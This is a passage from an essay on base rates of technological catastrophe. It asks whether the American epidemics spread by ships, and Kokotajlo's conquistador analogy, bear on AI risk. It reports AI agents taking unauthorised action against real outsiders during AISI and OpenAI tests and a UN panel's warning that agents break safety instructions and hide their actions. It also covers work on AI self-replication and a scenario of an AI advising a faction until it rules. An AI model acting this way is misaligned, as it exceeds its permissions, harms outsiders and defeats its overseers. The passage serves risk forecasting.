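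Reclassifying these epidemics raises the share of Steinhardt's catastrophes that involved technology, but it doesn't change their overall rate, because he already includes both Mexican epidemics and the 1918 influenza among his 11 fast events since 1500. Ships carried the infection in two of the 11 events (18%, or one every 260 years), or in three if cocoliztli came from overseas (27%, or one every 175 years). A forecaster can therefore accept Steinhardt's base rate for catastrophes in general and still reject his inference that new technologies have contributed little to it.

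The 10% threshold is different, because Steinhardt lists no event of that size after 1500 and extrapolated a rate of one every five centuries. If the Great Dying killed 10% of humanity, there has been one such event since 1500, which matches his rate. The match is partly luck, since he extrapolated from events that lasted less than a decade and the Great Dying lasted more than ten times as long.

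### Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction

Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to human extinction. To build his class of threatening inventions, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story about how they would risk something like extinction. His formula, 1 ÷ (2 + 2n), is the Jeffreys estimate for a count of zero:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

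He counted threatening inventions in three ways. First, he counted each invention separately. Second, he grouped them into distinct categories, so that an invention and the later one that made it obsolete count together. Third, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening. The numbers of inventions in the table follow from his results and formula.

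| Way of counting | Inventions in the fifty-year estimate | Extinction within ten years | Extinction within fifty years | Upper bound for fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention | 81 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories | 9 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Share of emerging technologies | about 7 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The fifty-year estimates range from 0.6% to 6.3%, with a weighted average of 3.9%. None of the inventions caused extinction, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how finely the forecaster divided them. Listing more inventions lowers the estimated risk from each one.

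Each upper bound is the risk per invention at which there would be only a 1% chance of n inventions without an extinction. The formula is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). With nine categories, the upper bound is 40% per category, so nine cases can rule out very little.

The fifty-year figures are barely higher than the ten-year figures, although the inventions had five times as long to do harm. The method does not make the risk grow with time, so the small difference comes only from the size of the class. The ten-year estimates use a larger class of about 91 inventions, 10 categories and 7.5 technologies, probably because some inventions are old enough for a ten-year record but not a fifty-year one.

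Freitas-Groff warns that these estimates depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has observed human extinction. With the same record of nine categories, the Jeffreys prior gives 5%, Laplace's rule would give 9.1%, and a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, which starts from a 1% chance of extinction, would give 0.1%. He thinks his figures are probably too high, since they begin at 50% and ignore other evidence, such as humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He found that the prior mattered less when he estimated how often major inventions transform the world, because some have done so.

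The American epidemics don't change his extinction figures, however a forecaster attributes them, because they didn't cause extinction. Ships and livestock are linked to tens of millions of deaths, but adding them to his nine categories would lower the next invention's estimated extinction risk from 5.0% to 4.2%. The number of categories would rise to 11, while the number of extinctions would still be zero.

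That result shows a limitation of counting only extinctions, since near misses don't affect the estimate. But an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity may not come very close to causing extinction. Steinhardt explains that new pathogens don't usually wipe out their hosts, because an infection that kills too many of them runs out of victims. The exceptions tend to be pathogens that stay infectious for a long time or can live in another species that they harm less. Freitas-Groff adds that it is difficult to kill everyone by accident. The Great Dying is therefore much better evidence about the risk of losing a tenth of humanity than about the risk of losing everyone.

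His time limits would also change the count for smaller catastrophes. If a technology counts only when it kills 10% of humanity within fifty years of its invention, neither the ship nor domesticated animals count, because both were more than fifty years old when the American epidemics began.

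## Whether the epidemics are evidence about AI

Attributing the Great Dying to ocean sailing raises the base rate of catastrophe for general-purpose technologies. The higher rate matters for AI only if AI resembles ships in the ways that made ships deadly. An AI disaster might share four features of the American epidemics: the deaths were an unforeseen by-product of ordinary use, most of the victims had not adopted the technology, the cause of death spread by copying itself, and the deaths came long after the invention.

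### Features that ships and AI may share

Sailors carried smallpox across the Atlantic without intending to, and AI can also cause unintended harm in normal use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes an example. Hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the inputs during its development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the illness.

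AI clearly shares this feature for accidents of that size. A worldwide AI disaster would surprise people less than the American epidemics did, because researchers have published warnings about one for decades. But engineers can't learn from a general warning which system will fail, or how.

AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, as ships did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had such a case in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, which staff ran with several models, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations that had no part in the test. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI describes the activity as potentially harmful, which is much less serious than a catastrophe.

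Most European sailors had already had smallpox, so the people who ran the voyages had little to fear from the disease their ships carried. AI developers would have no such protection from a worldwide disaster, which gives them a reason for caution that shipowners lacked. But it also means that an AI disaster might affect most of the world, which the American epidemics did not.

Self-copying made the epidemics much larger than the event that started them. One smallpox patient could start an epidemic that killed millions, while a shipload of poison could have killed only as many people as the cargo allowed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, reports that models were improving at several of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, but only in controlled and simplified settings. Reuters' *AI models may soon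 self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that small models could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while some stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic thinks small models could complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

Outside experts disagree about how worrying this is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knows how likely such an outbreak is.

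Like measles, a self-copying program keeps spreading only if each copy produces more than one other on average. This can happen even with a low success rate, since a copy that makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them produces two more. But smallpox destroys its victims' tissues as it reproduces, while a copied AI model would need some separate way to cause deaths.

It is too early to say whether AI's worst effects will come after a long delay. The American epidemics came about a century after shipwrights developed the three-masted ship and thousands of years after people began keeping cattle. Anyone who reviewed either technology's record in 1500 would have found no epidemic in the Americas to attribute to it. The large language models behind current AI systems have been in wide use for only about four years, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will come.

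These four features don't count equally, because several of them are common among technologies that never killed a tenth of humanity. Engines that burn coal and oil warm the climate. Their inventors didn't foresee this, the warming harms people who have never owned an engine, and it became noticeable more than a century after the steam engine spread. So the by-product, the outside victims and the delay can't explain why ships were linked to far more deaths than most other technologies on the list.

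Self-copying explains more, because it let a few infected people start epidemics that killed millions, but it isn't enough by itself. Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet since the 1980s and cost companies a great deal of money without killing people on a large scale. The epidemics are therefore most comparable to an AI system that can both spread without help and kill people.

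### Pathogens as a separate class

Someone can accept that ships carried smallpox and still think the Great Dying belongs in a different reference class, because pathogens killed the victims. They would compare it with other new pathogens or other conquests. The number of technologies counted as having caused a catastrophe would then return to zero, and the base rate for AI would return to about 2%.

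Moving the Great Dying out of the technology class makes it irrelevant to AI only if AI doesn't also belong in the class it moves to. Steinhardt worries about AI mainly because he thinks it resembles new organisms and organised groups more than earlier technologies. If he is right, the Great Dying is still evidence about AI, because it belongs to the class that AI resembles more.

AI could also cause deaths through a pathogen. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts are almost five times more likely to write feasible laboratory protocols for recreating a virus with AI models than with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is only part of the work, and making a virus is still much harder than carrying one onto a ship. But a forecaster can't dismiss the American deaths as irrelevant to AI just because infections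 caused them.

A better reason to discount the Great Dying is that people in the sixteenth century knew nothing about germs and had no vaccines. If ships carried smallpox to an unexposed population today, doctors would recognise it, isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone else. Far fewer people would die, so the sixteenth-century death toll overstates how dangerous ocean travel is now.

That discount applies to ships and infections, but not automatically to AI. For AI, the comparable question is how well engineers understand and can control the systems they build. In September 2026, a scientific panel on AI set up by the United Nations warned that current training can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. It is unclear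 whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them, which viruses can't do with a quarantine rule, even though they evolve.

Institutions can also learn from failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. This works when early failures are small enough to recover from. Mexico had no small early failure to learn from, because its first known smallpox epidemic may have killed 5 to 8 million people.

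A forecaster doesn't have to choose between including the ship and leaving it out. One option is to weight each past technology by how much it resembles AI. If the ship counts as half a case because its victims lacked medicine, the Jeffreys estimate falls from 6% to:

(0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (23.5 + 1) ≈ 4.1%

Someone who thinks the ship resembles AI more than the wheel or bronze does could instead give it full weight and the other 23 technologies half weight:

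(1 + 0.5) ÷ (12.5 + 1) ≈ 11.1%

The same history therefore supports anything from 4 to 11%, depending on how closely one thinks AI resembles the earlier technologies. This judgement is easy to get wrong because people make it after they know which technology was linked to mass death. The four features above have the same weakness. Anyone who starts from the epidemics and looks for features that AI shares will probably find some, and a critic who looks for differences will find those too.

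### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question in the debate.

Narayanan and Kapoor call even technologies as transformative as electricity "normal". They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their argument about speed runs as follows:

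1. Researchers invent better AI methods, sometimes very quickly.
2. Companies must then turn the methods into useful products, which takes longer where mistakes are costly. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing.
3. People and organisations must change how they work before the products have much effect.
4. The economic and social effects therefore arrive over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt.

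Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the third step. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar gap with AI in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are two years old, but the general argument doesn't depend on them.

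The American epidemics don't refute this view. The three-masted ship was a normal technology in the same sense, since it spread gradually and people controlled it throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A forecaster could agree that the median outcome involves no catastrophe and still put the chance of one at 6%.

The epidemics do undermine the step from "normal" to "safe". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. If the Great Dying counts as one of those harms, they include something far worse than inequality. As a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes, Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that they don't use "normal" to mean "mundane or predictable". Their view therefore leaves room for unforeseen disasters.

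The epidemics also show that slow adoption provides limited protection. Europeans had decades to get used to ocean-going ships, but people in the Americas began to die before they had adopted the ships, because a single infected passenger was enough to start an epidemic. Slow adoption reduces the danger from AI if the harm grows with the number of users, but it helps much less if a single system can do the damage.

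Two incidents in 2026 happened during tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not from development. One was the AISI incident. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hindustan Times reports that one of the models involved had not yet been released. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but both affected outsiders before the public could adopt the systems or adapt to them.

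Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for catastrophic risks by building resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. In the Americas, colonisation made it harder for survivors of the epidemics to recover. A plan for resilience therefore has to consider who will be in charge after the shock.

None of this supports the opposite view, that AI will become an independent agent that people can't control. Ships had no goals, but their passengers still set off epidemics, which suggests, if anything, that a technology can contribute to mass death without being intelligent. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent.

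Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, compares the whole disagreement to Europe's first years of contact with the Americas. In 1500 Europeans depended on reports from explorers who had every reason to exaggerate. Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, sorts today's opinions about AI by what a European might have believed then:

| Opinion about AI | Equivalent belief about the Americas in 1500 |
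|---|---|
| It will matter about as much as the internet | The new lands are a group of profitable islands |
| It will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution | They are whole continents that will make and break empires |
| It will bring utopia or doom | They hold the Fountain of Youth, and ordinary history is about to end |

Douthat thinks the belief in continents and empires was correct, because the voyages changed the world without changing the basics of human existence. That was true for Europeans, but doom was much closer to the truth for the peoples of the Americas, who may have lost nine-tenths of their population in a century. Douthat mentions that some decisions after Columbus were morally disastrous, but he doesn't discuss the epidemics. His comparison shows that a judgement about a technology's record depends heavily on whose experience the forecaster examines.

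He notes that the full importance of the Americas took decades or centuries to become clear, but he expects AI's effects to arrive much faster. If so, people will have less time to notice an unexpected harm and respond to it.

### Conquest as an analogy for AI takeover

Other writers use the same history to ask how a small but more capable group can overpower a large one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at the research group AI Impacts and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, chose these cases:

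- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.
- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and began a conquest that took several decades to complete.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

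Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons and ships helped but can't fully explain these victories. He gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from earlier campaigns. But they knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. He concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with only a modest advantage. By analogy, an AI system might not need futuristic weapons to take power. It could advise one human faction in a conflict with others and gradually become the real ruler.

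Several readers, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was a large part of why the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico it killed many of the people who might have organised a defence, while most Spaniards were immune. Africa seems to support the objection too, since Europeans did not conquer most of its interior until the late nineteenth century, after quinine had given them some protection against malaria.

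Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the limit and said his original claims had been correct.

The order of events gives Kokotajlo some support. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found local allies before smallpox swept through Mexico. No epidemic helped Afonso. A simple calculation also favours Kokotajlo's position. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, so even if disease had removed 90% of the Aztecs' strength, the Spaniards would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one.

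But the calculation assumes that a society loses strength in proportion to its deaths. An epidemic can do more damage if it kills commanders, leaves crops unharvested and makes survivors doubt their rulers. The calculation also treats the Spaniards as if they fought alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The conquest of Tenochtitlan was partly a war between Indigenous states, and the Spaniards took control of the winning side.

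The disease objection applies less to Afonso's campaign, but the campaign is a weaker parallel to an AI takeover because he captured ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked three lucky successes, and argues that the conquistadors had few failures. But some of their failures were serious. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four returned. One success is enough to prove that such conquests are possible, but estimating how often small forces win requires counting the failures too.

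Writers on AI risk have since added more conquests to the list, including the Norman conquest of England, the British colonisation of Australia and the East India Company's rule in India. The longer list makes the danger easier to imagine, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has listed the failed attempts. Critics of these comparisons point out that disease, which neither side understood, did the greatest harm in the Americas. They suggest antibiotic resistance as a better analogy for AI, because people created that danger by using a valuable tool carelessly.

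### Why the same deaths should not count twice

In the base-rate argument, AI is like the ship, a tool that carried something deadly, while in the conquest analogy it is like the Spaniards, who had goals and made plans. A forecaster may find both comparisons useful, but they are not independent evidence because they draw on many of the same events.

Suppose a forecaster counts the Great Dying as a catastrophe caused by ships, and so raises their estimate of AI risk from 2% to 6%. They then read about Cortés and decide that the conquest of Mexico shows how badly contact with a more capable party can end, so they triple the odds, which raises the estimate to about 16%. But the deaths in Mexico were already part of the reason for moving to 6%, so the forecaster has counted them twice.

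The conquest should change the estimate only by as much as it adds to what the forecaster already knows:

further change in odds = (chance of the new details if AI is dangerous, given the deaths) ÷ (chance of the new details if AI is safe, given the deaths)

If the story of Cortés adds nothing beyond the deaths, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 6%. Some parts of the story may add a little, such as the fact that a few hundred strangers could win over powerful local allies, which can't be inferred from the death toll. If this made a dangerous AI slightly more plausible and justified multiplying the odds by 1.2, the estimate would rise to about 7%. These multipliers are only illustrative.

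Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by leaving the epidemics out of the record of technology because conquerors were responsible, then rejecting the conquest analogy because disease was responsible. Tens of millions of deaths would then count in neither argument. Someone who attributes the deaths mainly to disease still has to decide whether the ships that carried it count, and someone who attributes them mainly to conquest has to decide whether AI could give one group similar power.

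Of all the parts of the analogy, Afonso's victories in the Indian Ocean overlap least with the base rate, because no epidemic helped him and the death toll of the Great Dying doesn't include his victims. A forecaster could use them alongside the higher count without counting any deaths twice. But they are evidence about whether a small force can defeat larger ones, and have little bearing on how often a technology kills a tenth of humanity.
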